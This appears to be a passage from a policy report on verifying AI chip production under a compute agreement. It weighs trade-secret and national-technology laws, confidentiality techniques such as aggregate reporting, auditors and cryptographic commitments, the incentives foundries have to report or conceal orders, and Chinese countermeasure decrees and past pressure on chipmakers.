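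Even then, the file might not show how well the chip performs, which is partly why BIS based its presumption on the manufacturing process and the number of transistors. Nobody needs to open the file to count chips, so the ban on analysis would do little to hinder a count. The ban would matter more if a compute agreement treated chips differently depending on what their circuits were designed to do.

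### Trade-secret law

A customer's orders can be trade secrets even if the contract is vague. Taiwan's *Trade Secrets Act* (Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2020) covers any information used in production, sales or operations that is not generally known in the field, that has economic value because it is secret, and that its owner takes reasonable care to keep secret. The number of accelerators Nvidia has ordered for next spring would very likely qualify.

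Under the act, a company that discloses such information in breach of a duty of secrecy can owe damages, and a court can award up to three times the proven loss if the breach was intentional. Criminal penalties, which run from one to ten years in prison if the person meant the secret for use abroad, apply only to someone who meant to make an illicit gain or harm the secret's owner. An honest report to a treaty body would be unlikely to meet that test. But Chambers, a legal publisher, notes that Taiwan's penal code separately punishes people who reveal business secrets in breach of a legal or contractual duty, even if the information doesn't count as a trade secret because its owner did too little to protect it.

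Several of the act's provisions apply only to disclosure "without due cause". A Taiwanese law ordering TSMC to report would surely count as due cause. It is less clear whether an American order would, and a non-binding request from abroad probably would not. ASML is in a similar position in the Netherlands. Under the EU's 2016 trade-secrets directive, disclosing a secret is lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. Trade-secret law is therefore a serious obstacle to companies volunteering customer data, but only a small one if their home country's law requires them to report it.

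The Taiwanese act also covers officials who receive secrets through their work, and raises the criminal penalties by up to half if they leak them. That should reassure TSMC's customers about reports that stay with Taiwan's government. It should reassure them less about data passed to a treaty body, because the staff of international organisations usually have immunity from national courts for their official acts. Customers might insist that the treaty body agree in advance to lift the immunity of anyone accused of leaking.

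### Rules on nationally important technology

Even if a customer waives its contractual right to confidentiality, laws that protect national technology still apply. Under South Korea's *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023), the Minister of Trade, Industry and Energy draws up a list of "national core technologies". A company needs approval to export a listed technology if the government helped pay for its development. Otherwise, it must report the export in advance, and the minister can forbid it on national security grounds.

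"Export" has a broad meaning here. The Seoul law firm Shin & Kim lists examples from the ministry's decree and guidelines, including giving foreign governments or institutions technical material they need for a certification or approval, and submitting material on a core technology to a foreign court. An American order to produce documents may therefore excuse SK Hynix for a breach of contract, but the company could still need the ministry's approval before it complies.

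In July 2025 South Korea also raised the maximum fine for leaking a core technology abroad from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion won (about $5 million at early 2023 exchange rates), according to Financial News' *National Core Technology Leakage Fine 1.5 Billion → 6.5 Billion* (2025).

The act protects methods and technical information, so it might cover yields but probably not a count of memory stacks or a list of buyers. SK Hynix could ask the ministry in advance whether particular data involve a core technology. The ministry, like other state agencies, may disclose information on core technologies only if this is unlikely to harm national security or the economy, and only after consulting those affected and putting the case to a committee. A Korean reporting law would have to specify whether this procedure applies to every declaration the ministry sends to a treaty body.

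Taiwan's equivalent targets people who steal secrets more than companies that own them. Article 3 of its National Security Act forbids anyone to disclose certain trade secrets for a foreign country without authorisation (quoted in English in Lee and Li's *Announcement of National Core Key Technologies*). The prison term is five to twelve years, according to TIPLO's *Legislature approves amendment to National Security Act to protect national core technology* (2022). The first list of protected technologies, from December 2023, had 22 entries. One covers manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below, and another covers advanced packaging, so the list includes nearly everything TSMC does for AI chips. By November 2026 the list had 42 entries, and the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN (2026) reported that the government planned to add four more by the end of the year.

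TSMC can authorise the release of its own process data, so the law wouldn't stop the company from reporting them, but an employee can't give that authorisation. This is a problem for the earlier idea of a confidential line for chip workers to report to a treaty body, because the law also covers disclosure for organisations that foreign countries or mainland China have set up. A body founded by the United States and China would arguably be one. A worker who sent it production recipes could go to prison, and one who sent only wafer counts might be unsure whether that was illegal.

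Taiwanese workers have reason to take the risk seriously. In July 2026, Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the appeals of two former TSMC employees convicted of leaking trade secrets, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). Their case did not involve arms control, but whistleblowers for a compute agreement would need an explicit exemption.

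### Reporting totals instead of customers

A law requiring chipmakers to report would free them from most of their confidentiality duties, but their customers would still want protection from leaks. In 2021 the US Commerce Department offered a confidential channel, but TSMC and Samsung still left customer information out of their responses. A monitor might likewise have to accept less information than it wanted.

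The 2021 compromise was to report totals by category. Suppose a foundry reports making one million AI processors in a year without saying for whom. A monitor can add this to other foundries' totals and follow the growth of the world's computing power. But if the foundry secretly sends 50,000 of them to a buyer outside the agreement, the total stays the same. The monitor also can't ask the customers whether they received what the foundry sold them, because it doesn't know who they are.

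Reporting only totals also makes the comparison with memory unreliable. If the monitor doesn't know how many of the accelerators are the larger model, which has twelve memory stacks, it can't distinguish a change in the mix of models from the use of stacks in undeclared accelerators.

Totals also hide little in an industry with so few companies. If two designers account for nearly all of a category, each can subtract its own orders from the total and learn the other's. Statistical offices avoid this by withholding figures that cover only a few companies or that one company dominates. Such a rule might leave almost nothing to publish about AI chips. The monitor would do better to receive the detailed figures and publish only broad totals, but companies would then have to trust the monitor.

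### Reporting later

Order figures lose much of their value with time. Before a launch they can reveal a designer's plans, but a year later the product is on sale and competitors have a fair idea of how well it is selling. Companies might agree to report detailed figures if they could do so twelve months late.

The monitor's data would then be out of date. If production doubled every year, the register would be missing the latest year's output, which would be about half of all the chips ever made. Inspectors would also arrive too late for a physical count, since the packaging plant would have used its stock of memory chips and the foundry might have destroyed its rejects.

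Companies could instead report to the monitor on time, and the monitor could wait a year before passing the details on to member states. During that year, the states would have to rely on the monitor's staff to warn them of any problems.

### Limiting who reads the reports

TSMC already lets only authorised staff open a given customer's data, and a monitor could restrict access in the same way. A small team might read the reports on computers without an internet connection, or in a room at the company's offices without being allowed to take copies away. The IAEA has a comparable duty to protect the industrial secrets it learns from nuclear plants.

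If the monitor has one analyst read only TSMC's figures and another only SK Hynix's, a leak does less damage, but nobody can see when the memory doesn't match the processors. At least one team has to see both sets of figures. That team would know more about the AI industry than any company in it, and every large intelligence service would want to recruit one of its members.

If the team reported only that the accounts balanced, member states could not check its work. The US government could not compare a Chinese buyer's name with its own intelligence, and China would have the same difficulty with American buyers. Each government might accept this if some of its own nationals were on the team, though companies would see those people as the most likely to leak information.

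### Using independent auditors

An auditor could read all of a chipmaker's records and give the monitor only a conclusion, such as that the company's reported total is correct to within one percent. Chipmakers would probably find this easier to accept than government inspectors, because they already use auditors and can sue them for breaking confidence.

The monitor would no longer see the evidence, so it could not pursue questions the auditor hadn't thought of. It would also depend on the auditor's competence and honesty. The accounting firm EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before it emerged in 2020 that €1.9 billion of Wirecard's cash probably didn't exist. An auditor chosen and paid by the monitor would have less reason to please the company it audited.

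Separate auditors can each report accurate figures and still miss a discrepancy between them. In the earlier invented example, the foundry's auditor would confirm 420,000 working chips and the memory makers' auditors would confirm 1,900,000 stacks, but nobody would notice that 220,000 stacks were left over. To catch this, one firm would have to audit the whole supply chain, or the auditors would have to share their figures for each product.

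### Committing to figures without showing them

A company can use cryptography to commit to a figure now and decide later whether to reveal it. It runs the figure and a long random number through a standard mathematical function and sends the monitor the result, called a commitment. The monitor can't work out the figure from the commitment. If the company later reveals the figure and the random number, the monitor can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches. Without the random number, the monitor could find the figure by trying every plausible quantity until one matched.

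Some commitments also allow arithmetic on hidden figures. In a scheme named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, the commitment to a figure m is

C = g^m × h^r,

where r is the random number and g and h are fixed public values. The calculation keeps only remainders after division by a very large prime number. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their figures. A foundry could therefore commit to its sales to each customer and reveal only the total, and the monitor could check that the hidden figures add up to it.

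The same method can compare figures from different companies. In the invented example, each working chip needs four stacks of memory. The foundry commits to its number of chips, m, and the memory makers commit to their number of stacks, s. The monitor divides the memory commitment by the fourth power of the foundry's, which gives a commitment to s − 4m. The companies then help the monitor open only that result. Each side adds the same secret random values to the numbers it sends, and these values cancel out when the monitor subtracts one side's numbers from the other's. The monitor learns that 220,000 stacks are left over, but not the total number of chips or stacks.

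Such a check could work even between companies that don't trust the monitor, but it can't show that the original figures were true, because a company can commit to a false number. The monitor also can't see a suspicious buyer's name or tell whether the leftover memory is in a warehouse or in undeclared accelerators. To find out, it would have to ask for the details that the commitments were meant to hide.

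A monitor could reduce the risk of false figures by opening a few records at random and checking them against the goods. Suppose a foundry commits to 500 sales records, of which five are false, and the monitor opens 50. The monitor has about a 41 percent chance of picking at least one false record. If it did this every quarter and the foundry kept cheating at the same rate, the chance of catching it within a year would be about 88 percent. But this check would miss any sale that the foundry never recorded, because that sale would not be among the 500.

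## What companies gain and lose by reporting

A foundry may earn more by leaving an order out of its reports, even if it can legally report the order and keep the details from its competitors. Its managers have to weigh the business they would lose by reporting against what they would gain and what would happen if someone discovered the omission.

### What reporting costs

Lost orders may be the largest cost of reporting. Most customers would probably keep buying from a foundry that reported them, since they have nothing to hide and need the chips. But a buyer acting for a restricted company would go elsewhere, and so might an honest designer that wanted to keep a new product secret. A company can also lose an order if the authority blocks the sale after reading the report.

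Customers who stay might still worry about leaks, and could tell their foundry about new products later or give some of their orders to another foundry. TSMC treats its customers' trust as a commercial asset. Asked about Samsung and Intel in July 2026, it said that competitors had money and political support, but that technology, manufacturing and customer trust were the key to winning in the long run, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

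Figures on stocks and spare capacity can also weaken a company's position in price negotiations. If Nvidia learned that SK Hynix had a large stock of unsold memory, it would ask for a discount. South Korean chipmakers feared something similar in 2021.

Compliance staff would cost far less. A company that employed 50 people at $200,000 each to prepare its reports would spend $10 million a year. On its October 2026 earnings call, TSMC reported quarterly revenue of $46.7 billion, or about $10 million every half hour.

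### What a company gets in return

Reporting offers some legal protection. A foundry that unknowingly sells to a front company can later show that it told the authority which company was buying and how many chips that company ordered. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that such a sale is discovered, and that the fine is $1 billion for a foundry that did not report the sale but $200 million for one that did. Reporting then saves an average of $16 million a year, more than the 50 staff cost.

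Access to American technology and customers is worth much more. ASML makes important parts of its EUV light sources in San Diego. Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* describes the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress under which foreign companies that ignored American restrictions on business with China could lose US components, software or customers. The bill covers sales and servicing, but Congress could attach the same penalties to a duty to report. TSMC would be very exposed, because customers based in North America provided 75 percent of its revenue in 2025 (TSMC, 2026).

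Governments can also pay for information with subsidies. In 2024 the United States awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion for its Arizona plants and SK Hynix up to $458 million for a packaging plant in Indiana. Companies that take this money must limit their expansion in China for ten years and notify the Commerce Department of certain plans to expand there. But TSMC's whole award is only about a tenth of the $60 billion to $64 billion it intends to invest in 2026. A subsidy of that size would hardly persuade TSMC to accept a reporting duty that drove away a major customer.

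### When reporting pays

If a company thinks only about money, reporting pays when

chance of detection × penalty for concealment > profit lost by reporting.

In a hypothetical case, a buyer will cancel its order if the foundry reports it. The order would bring the foundry $250 million in profit, and the penalty for hiding it is $1 billion. The foundry does better to report if the chance of detection is above 25 percent, because the expected penalty is then more than $250 million. If the chance is only 10 percent, the expected penalty is $100 million, and the foundry does better to hide the order. At that chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $2.5 billion to make reporting the better choice.

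The penalty rules affect the result. If the authority also confiscates the $250 million when it catches the foundry, the foundry risks $1.25 billion in total, and a chance of detection above 20 percent is enough.

How long the foundry must keep its records also matters. Suppose inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding the hidden order in any one year, and the foundry must keep its records for five years. The chance that they find it at some point is then about 41 percent, which makes the $1 billion penalty large enough. If the foundry could destroy its records after a year, the penalty would be far too small.

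The profit lost by reporting can be much smaller than the profit on the order. A foundry with a waiting list can offer the same production slot to the next customer. If that customer's order would bring in $230 million, the foundry loses only $20 million by reporting, and a 2 percent chance of detection is enough to make reporting worthwhile. In a slump, with production lines idle, the foundry would again lose the full $250 million.

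But a shortage also makes secret buyers willing to pay more. If a buyer who can't get chips legally offers enough to raise the profit to $500 million, the foundry gives up $270 million by turning to the next customer. The chance of detection would then have to be above 27 percent to deter the sale. Long waiting lists therefore reduce the cost of losing an ordinary customer, but they don't necessarily stop a foundry from secretly supplying a desperate one.

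### What the condition leaves out

TSMC could easily pay a fine of $1 billion. The company forecast revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion for the last quarter of 2026, with an operating margin of 56.5 to 58.5 percent, which works out to about $1 billion of operating profit every three days.

Losing licences would hurt far more, but a government might hesitate to take them away. Suppose a ban on using American technology would cost the foundry $25 billion and the chance of detection is 10 percent. If the foundry thinks one detected violation in 20 would lead to a ban, the ban adds $1.25 billion to the average penalty. The expected loss is then $225 million, so hiding the $250 million order is still slightly profitable. If the foundry expects a ban in one detected case out of ten, the expected loss rises to $350 million and reporting pays.

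The credibility of the threat therefore matters more than its size. The United States could hardly cut off TSMC without stopping production of Nvidia's and Apple's chips. It could more plausibly suspend a licence for one factory or one type of product.

The effect on reputation is harder to estimate. Customers rely on a foundry's own figures for yields and delivery dates, and they might wonder whether a foundry that lied to a government was also lying to them. But some customers might quietly approve of a supplier that protected a buyer's secrets.

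The interests of the people who decide whether to report also differ from the company's. A manager who could go to prison does not personally receive the $250 million. But a sales manager whose bonus depends on this year's orders may have left long before an investigation begins. The authority could reduce this problem by making a senior executive sign each report. Since 2002, chief executives of companies listed in the United States have had to personally certify their companies' accounts, and a wilfully false certificate can bring up to 20 years in prison. TSMC and ASML, which are listed there, already file such certificates.

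### How ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix compare

| Company | Sales to China | Main customers | Unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | About 20% of sales expected for 2026 | A handful of companies buy EUV machines | Demand above planned supply in 2027 and 2028 |
| TSMC | 9% of revenue in 2025 | Ten customers provided 76% of revenue in 2024 | Advanced packaging still short in July 2026 |
| SK Hynix | HBM sales restricted; ordinary memory still sold there | Nvidia is the most important HBM buyer | Customers had taken up all 2026 output by October 2025 |

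ASML depends most on Chinese customers for the products worth tracking under an agreement. According to The Edge Singapore, China accounted for 42 percent of ASML's system sales in the third quarter of 2025, up from 27 percent in the previous quarter. ASML (2025) expected its Chinese sales to decline significantly in 2026 but did not expect its total sales to fall.

In October, ASML forecast total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for 2026, the midpoint of which is about 36 percent above 2025 sales, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026). China's expected share of 20 percent would still be worth about €9 billion. 钛媒体's *阿斯麦CFO：2026年中国大陆市场销售额占比预计维持在20%左右，相比此前预期没有变化* (2026) reported in July that ASML had raised its forecast for total sales while China's expected share stayed the same, so the expected amount from China had grown.

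ASML could replace at least some Chinese orders. Its customers generally expect shortages to last until 2028 or later, and some have begun discussing orders for 2029 and 2030. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reports that the company's planned supply will not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028. Gore-Langton (2026) writes in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028. The 2027 plan covers both standard EUV machines and immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind of DUV. A manufacturer outside China might therefore buy an immersion machine that a Chinese customer refused under a reporting rule, but older DUV models would be harder to sell elsewhere.

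TSMC earns a smaller share of its revenue in China, but that share was still 9 percent in 2025, or about $11 billion. It also owns factories in Nanjing and Shanghai, which make older 16- and 28-nanometre chips. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2025 Overseas Split* (2026) puts their combined net profit for 2025 at about NT$39.2 billion, or $1.25 billion, and describes them as the main source of profit among TSMC's overseas plants. Those chips would matter little to a compute agreement, but China could retaliate against the factories.

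TSMC's largest customers matter more to its decision. The ten largest provided 68 percent of its revenue in 2022 and 76 percent in 2024, according to TSMC. The research firm DIGITIMES expected Nvidia and Apple together to provide more than 40 percent in 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom*. Nvidia is reportedly the "Customer A" in TSMC's 2025 annual report.

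Customers such as Nvidia and Apple can bargain hard over what TSMC reports, but they would struggle to leave. TSMC had about 70 percent of the world foundry market at the end of 2025, while Samsung had 7.2 percent for the year and China's SMIC 5.3 percent, according to Focus Taiwan. If Nvidia and Apple accepted reporting, TSMC would have little reason to risk their business, or its access to American technology, for a small secret buyer. At TSMC's current margins, a hypothetical secret order with $250 million of profit would bring in about $435 million in sales, less than 1 percent of a quarter's revenue.

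SK Hynix faces a greater risk of losing customers. Its recent loss of HBM market share to Samsung shows that buyers can shift their orders. If SK Hynix alone reported its customers, Samsung could offer similar memory with more privacy. Strong demand protects SK Hynix for now, because Samsung and Micron can't quickly make enough HBM to replace its supply.

A compute agreement would probably cover little of what SK Hynix sells in China, because the United States already restricts HBM sales there and ordinary memory would probably fall outside the agreement. But the company makes a large part of its ordinary memory at a factory in Wuxi, so it would have to consider how Beijing might respond to its reports.

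### Why a company might welcome a duty that binds its rivals

Suppose two memory makers, A and B, each earn $10 billion a year. Reporting costs $10 million in staff and software. If only one company reports, customers worth $1 billion in profit move to the other. These figures are also invented:

| Who reports | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Only A | $8.99 billion | $11 billion |
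| Both | $9.99 billion | $9.99 billion |

Company A would lose just over $1 billion by volunteering to report, but only $10 million if the law required the same of Company B. A would therefore accept a law covering both companies in return for any benefit worth more than $10 million, such as secure access to American equipment. If its own country's law already required A alone to report, A might lobby to extend the requirement to B.

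A common duty to report also gives each company a reason to cheat. If A reports honestly and B secretly promises its customers privacy, B earns $11 billion instead of $9.99 billion. A fine of $1 billion would not prevent this even if the authority caught B every time. With a 25 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion. If A suspected B of cheating, A would have a strong reason to tell the authority, because it would be losing customers to B.

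More reports also make detection more likely. A foundry that hides an order when nobody else reports may face only a 10 percent chance of being caught. If memory makers and packaging companies must also report, the chance could rise to 30 percent. In the earlier example, the same $1 billion penalty would be enough to make reporting more profitable than hiding the order.

The reporting duty has to cover every supplier a customer could turn to. If Chinese foundries and toolmakers stayed outside the agreement, they could offer secrecy that TSMC and ASML could not. Large customers might also make their own chips. TSMC has discussed working with Terafab, a chip factory planned by Elon Musk, but TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, insisted that TSMC would have to run any plant they shared. If Musk built a plant without TSMC, an agreement limited to foundries' sales to outside customers would not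 cover its output.

Identical rules can still hurt small companies more. A reporting system that costs $10 million a year would take less than 0.01 percent of TSMC's revenue but 2 percent of the revenue of a foundry with $500 million in sales. Large companies sometimes support regulation for this reason. An agreement could exempt foundries that make no advanced chips, or let small ones file a simpler report, as long as a large buyer could not avoid detection by spreading its orders among them.

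### Counting chips and capping them

If a treaty only counts chips, a foundry can report its entire output and still sell all of it. It loses money only if some buyers want secrecy. If the treaty caps the number of chips, a foundry that reports its entire output loses the sales it could have made by hiding the chips above the limit.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a foundry can make 1.2 million AI processors a year at a profit of $2,000 each. Under a counting rule, buyers of 5,000 processors refuse to let the foundry report them. Under a capping rule, the foundry is allowed to make only one million a year. A cap on the whole industry would also make processors scarcer, so the profit on each might rise to $3,000.

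| Rule | Profit from concealment | Detection needed with a $1 billion penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Count only | $10 million | More than 1% |
| Cap, same prices | $400 million | More than 40% |
| Cap, higher prices | $600 million | More than 60% |

The reports can be identical in all three cases, but under a cap the authority should trust them less and would need much better inspections or a much larger penalty. Export controls create a similar motive when a report leads the government to block the sale.

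A cap can still benefit the industry as a whole. The foundry in the example earns $2.4 billion without a cap, but $3 billion under one, from one million processors sold at higher prices. Chipmakers might therefore all support a cap while each hopes to exceed its own share.

Members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, have for decades agreed to limit production and often exceeded their quotas, so OPEC judges compliance by outside estimates rather than members' own figures. A chip agreement would need similar independent evidence, such as memory makers' delivery records.

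Companies would also consider how governments might later use their reports. If TSMC believed that a count would lead to a cap, it might resist the count. If it expected governments to base quotas on past output, it might exaggerate its production to get a larger quota. Governments could avoid this by using output from before the negotiations began, which companies could no longer increase, but inspectors would still have to check the old records.

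### What industry bodies and advocates of stricter duties want

Chip industry associations favour open trade and predictable rules. The World Semiconductor Council brings together associations from the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China. In its joint statement of June 2026, the council urged governments to "avoid any actions that distort markets and disrupt trade" and to consult closely with industry (World Semiconductor Council, 2026). Executives from TSMC, Samsung and AMD led three of the delegations.

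The Council does not oppose collecting data. Its members already pool figures on their emissions of certain greenhouse gases and publish the totals. Five of the six associations have also contributed combined safety data. At the June meeting, individual associations said better data on supply chains was needed, and the Council has encouraged governments to share more information about their chip subsidies.

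Competitors from China, Taiwan and the United States can agree on a common way to report. But companies don't lose orders by reporting their total greenhouse gas emissions, and the Council took no position on naming customers to governments. Antitrust lawyers attended the whole meeting, presumably because competitors that exchange sensitive sales figures risk breaking competition law. Companies would have to send such figures to a government or treaty body instead of to one another.

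Advocates of stricter duties think the industry's commercial interests are the problem. In October 2025 a US House committee accused ASML and other toolmakers of strengthening China's chip industry and supporting its military, and called for tighter controls on their sales. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues goes further, proposing compulsory monitoring and possible caps on production. These advocates have good reason not to rely on a company's goodwill if it can make hundreds of millions of dollars from a hidden sale.

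ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, warned in October 2026 that the MATCH Act's restrictions on sales to China would be counterproductive because they would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an interest in keeping those sales, but the argument makes sense, since a Chinese chipmaker that can't buy from ASML has to find another supplier.

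Lost sales are a weaker argument against reporting, because ASML could still sell its machines. That may change if Chinese buyers get a good alternative. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, told Zhang that China's lithography industry would gradually become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. If so, a Chinese fab that disliked ASML's reports could buy a local machine instead, and reporting would cost ASML more than it does during the present shortage.

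The Dutch government also objects to Washington setting the rules. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said, "The Netherlands' starting point is that every country is responsible for its own laws." A reporting duty in Dutch law would meet that objection, but ASML would still want Japanese and Chinese toolmakers to have the same duty.

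## Chinese law and the risk of retaliation

SK Hynix could obey a South Korean reporting law and still be penalized in China, where it makes and sells much of its ordinary memory. In April 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued two regulations that give ministries wide powers against foreign companies. Decree 834 is meant to protect China's supply chains, and Decree 835 responds to foreign governments that apply their laws beyond their borders. Neither mentions reports on chip sales, but officials could use both against a company that tells a foreign authority about its Chinese customers.

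### Decree 834: information and supply chains

Article 13 lets the authorities act against anyone who breaks Chinese law by investigating supply chains, or collecting information about them, inside China. Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. The law firm CMS writes in *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* that the article creates no new prohibition and only refers to existing laws on national security, data and espionage. Morgan Lewis, another firm, lists it among the decree's new restrictions in *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). The wording supports CMS's reading, because the article applies only to someone who has already violated another rule.

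China's existing laws are already strict. Since 2021 the Data Security Law has forbidden anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. In 2023 Beijing's statistics bureau fined the Mintz Group, an American investigations firm, about $1.5 million for conducting surveys without a permit. Police had earlier detained five of its Chinese employees. That year China also took countermeasures against an American data firm it accused of gathering sensitive information on Xinjiang, a case described in Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*.

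It therefore matters where a chipmaker gets its figures. SK Hynix can use its own sales records to report from its headquarters in Icheon how much memory it sold to a buyer in Shanghai. But if it asks the buyer which data centre will use the memory, or sends an auditor to the buyer's warehouse, it is collecting information in China. The buyer would also have reason to refuse to cooperate. According to CTILS's *China Rolls Out Dedicated Countermeasure Provisions on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026), companies in China must see proof that the Chinese government has approved an overseas request before they help with it.

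Under Article 14, Chinese ministries can investigate a foreign state, region or international organisation that breaches international law by adopting discriminatory restrictions against China, or that helps to harm China's supply chains. The State Council can then restrict trade or charge special fees, and ministries can put the people and organisations responsible on a sanctions list. China could investigate a treaty body that collected chip data without Chinese consent, and could bar its staff from entering the country.

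Under Article 15, which covers foreign companies and individuals, ministries can investigate a company that violates "normal market transaction principles", for example by cutting off a Chinese customer or treating it worse than others, if this harms or threatens China's supply-chain security. Investigators can question the company and copy its documents. The State Council can then stop the company from trading with China, investing there or doing business with anyone in the country. The penalties can extend to other businesses that the company controls or helped to set up, and CMS notes that no minimum shareholding applies. Under Article 16, everyone in China must carry out these measures, including the company's Chinese subsidiaries.

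Reporting an order doesn't in itself interrupt the sale. SK Hynix could tell the South Korean government about an order from Shanghai and still deliver it, so Article 15 is a more direct threat to a company that refuses Chinese orders than to one that only reports them. But a duty to report only Chinese customers would look discriminatory, and a rule that covered every customer would be easier to defend. A report that led a government to block the sale might also count as helping to harm China's supply chains.

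### Decree 835: foreign measures that China considers improper

China's Ministry of Justice decides, together with other agencies, whether a foreign measure is improper. The text in Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026) lists what they have to consider:

- whether the measure violates international law and the basic norms of international relations
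- whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct it is regulating
- whether the measure endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or harms the rights of Chinese citizens and organisations
- any other factors they think relevant

A Dutch law requiring ASML to report machines shipped from Veldhoven would do well on the second point, because both the company and the shipment are Dutch. An American law requiring TSMC to report chips made in Taiwan for a Chinese-owned designer would do worse. The last point lets the ministry reach almost any conclusion.

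Once the ministry has judged a measure improper, no organisation or individual may carry it out or help others do so. The ministry "may" announce its decision but doesn't have to, so a company could in principle break the rule unknowingly.

A Chinese citizen or organisation with a special need to comply can apply to the ministry for an exemption, explaining why and how far it has to comply. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) interprets this as covering the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies but not their parents. On that reading, SK Hynix's subsidiary in Wuxi could ask for permission to send its production figures to Icheon for a report, but SK Hynix itself could not. According to CMS's *State Council Decree 835*, there was no public example of an exemption by late August 2026.

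The Chinese government can put foreign companies on a "malicious entity list" if they promote an improper measure or take part in carrying it out. It can then freeze their property in China, fine them, stop their trade and investment, and forbid people in China to give them data. Debevoise and Morgan Lewis think that "promote" could include lobbying. A memory maker that lobbied for a reporting law that also covered its rivals might therefore risk these penalties even before it filed a report.

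The ministry can also order a company to stop complying with a foreign measure. A Chinese buyer that loses business because a supplier complied can sue the supplier in a Chinese court. Zhong Lun mentions a Nanjing case, brought under an earlier law, in which a Chinese company recovered more than 80 million yuan from a foreign partner that had stopped paying it because of another country's sanctions.

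The ministry first used the decree on 15 May 2026, against the European Union's investigation of Nuctech, a partly state-owned Chinese maker of security scanners. The EU suspected that Chinese subsidies had given Nuctech an unfair advantage. On 19 August the ministry made a similar decision about an EU investigation of the online retailer JD.com. The ministry's spokesperson complained that the EU had demanded "extensive and unnecessary information" located in China, according to Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026).

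Both decisions were about a foreign authority asking for information, and a compute agreement would also involve such requests. *New rules on supply chain security and measures to counter extraterritorial jurisdiction* (Roberts, Zhang and Ke, 2026) treats the Nuctech decision as a sign that other regulators' demands for documents in China could lead to countermeasures if the regulator has no real connection to the matter. However, CMS point out that the JD.com decision neither stopped the EU's investigation nor disputed its right to investigate. The decision was aimed at the flow of information out of China, and it didn't specify which information was unnecessary. By late August the ministry had put nobody on the malicious entity list and issued no orders to individual companies.

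### The first blocking order

China's Ministry of Commerce issued its first blocking order on 2 May 2026 under its *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021), after leaving this power unused for more than five years. The rules allow the ministry to forbid compliance with a foreign law, and are meant for laws that stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with a third country.

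The order concerned American sanctions on five Chinese refiners and petrochemical companies, which the United States accused of trading in Iranian oil. The law firm Reed Smith explains that the ministry forbade Chinese citizens and organisations to recognise, enforce or comply with those sanctions. A Chinese bank that had closed one refiner's account because of the American sanctions would now be breaking Chinese law.

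The order doesn't affect chipmakers directly, and it blocks a ban on business rather than a duty to report. But if the ministry issued a similar order against an American rule on chip sales, TSMC's subsidiary in Nanjing would have to ignore the rule while its parent in Hsinchu obeyed it.

### Past pressure on chip companies

China has often pressured chip companies without using either decree. On 31 March 2023, the day Japan announced its export controls on chipmaking equipment, China's internet regulator opened a security review of Micron. In May the regulator decided that Micron's products posed a serious security risk and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It published no technical evidence. Micron estimated that about half of its sales to customers based in China were at risk, equal to a low double-digit percentage of its total revenue. Its Chinese server business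 never recovered, and in October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying data centres in China.

Other suppliers, including Samsung, SK Hynix and Chinese companies, could replace much of the memory that Micron had sold in China. This probably made the ban less harmful to China. It also means that a memory maker punished for reporting could lose customers to a rival that had not reported.

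In December 2024, a week after the United States announced new chip controls, China's market regulator began investigating whether Nvidia had broken the conditions for its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. The regulator had approved the deal on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025, during trade talks with the United States, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's competition law, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's annual sales.

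The second dispute bears more directly on monitoring. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed out that American legislators wanted exported chips to contain tracking technology. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring with chips that can prove their location. China would view those chips with the same suspicion unless it had agreed to them.

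The Nexperia case shows how much leverage a factory in China can give the Chinese government. Nexperia, which is based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and other products. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law to take control of important company decisions, because it feared that Nexperia's technology and production would move to China. Four days later China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged about 70 percent of its chips. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico.

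China exempted chips for civilian use in November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. The Netherlands suspended its order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it, but the dispute between Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese operations continued.

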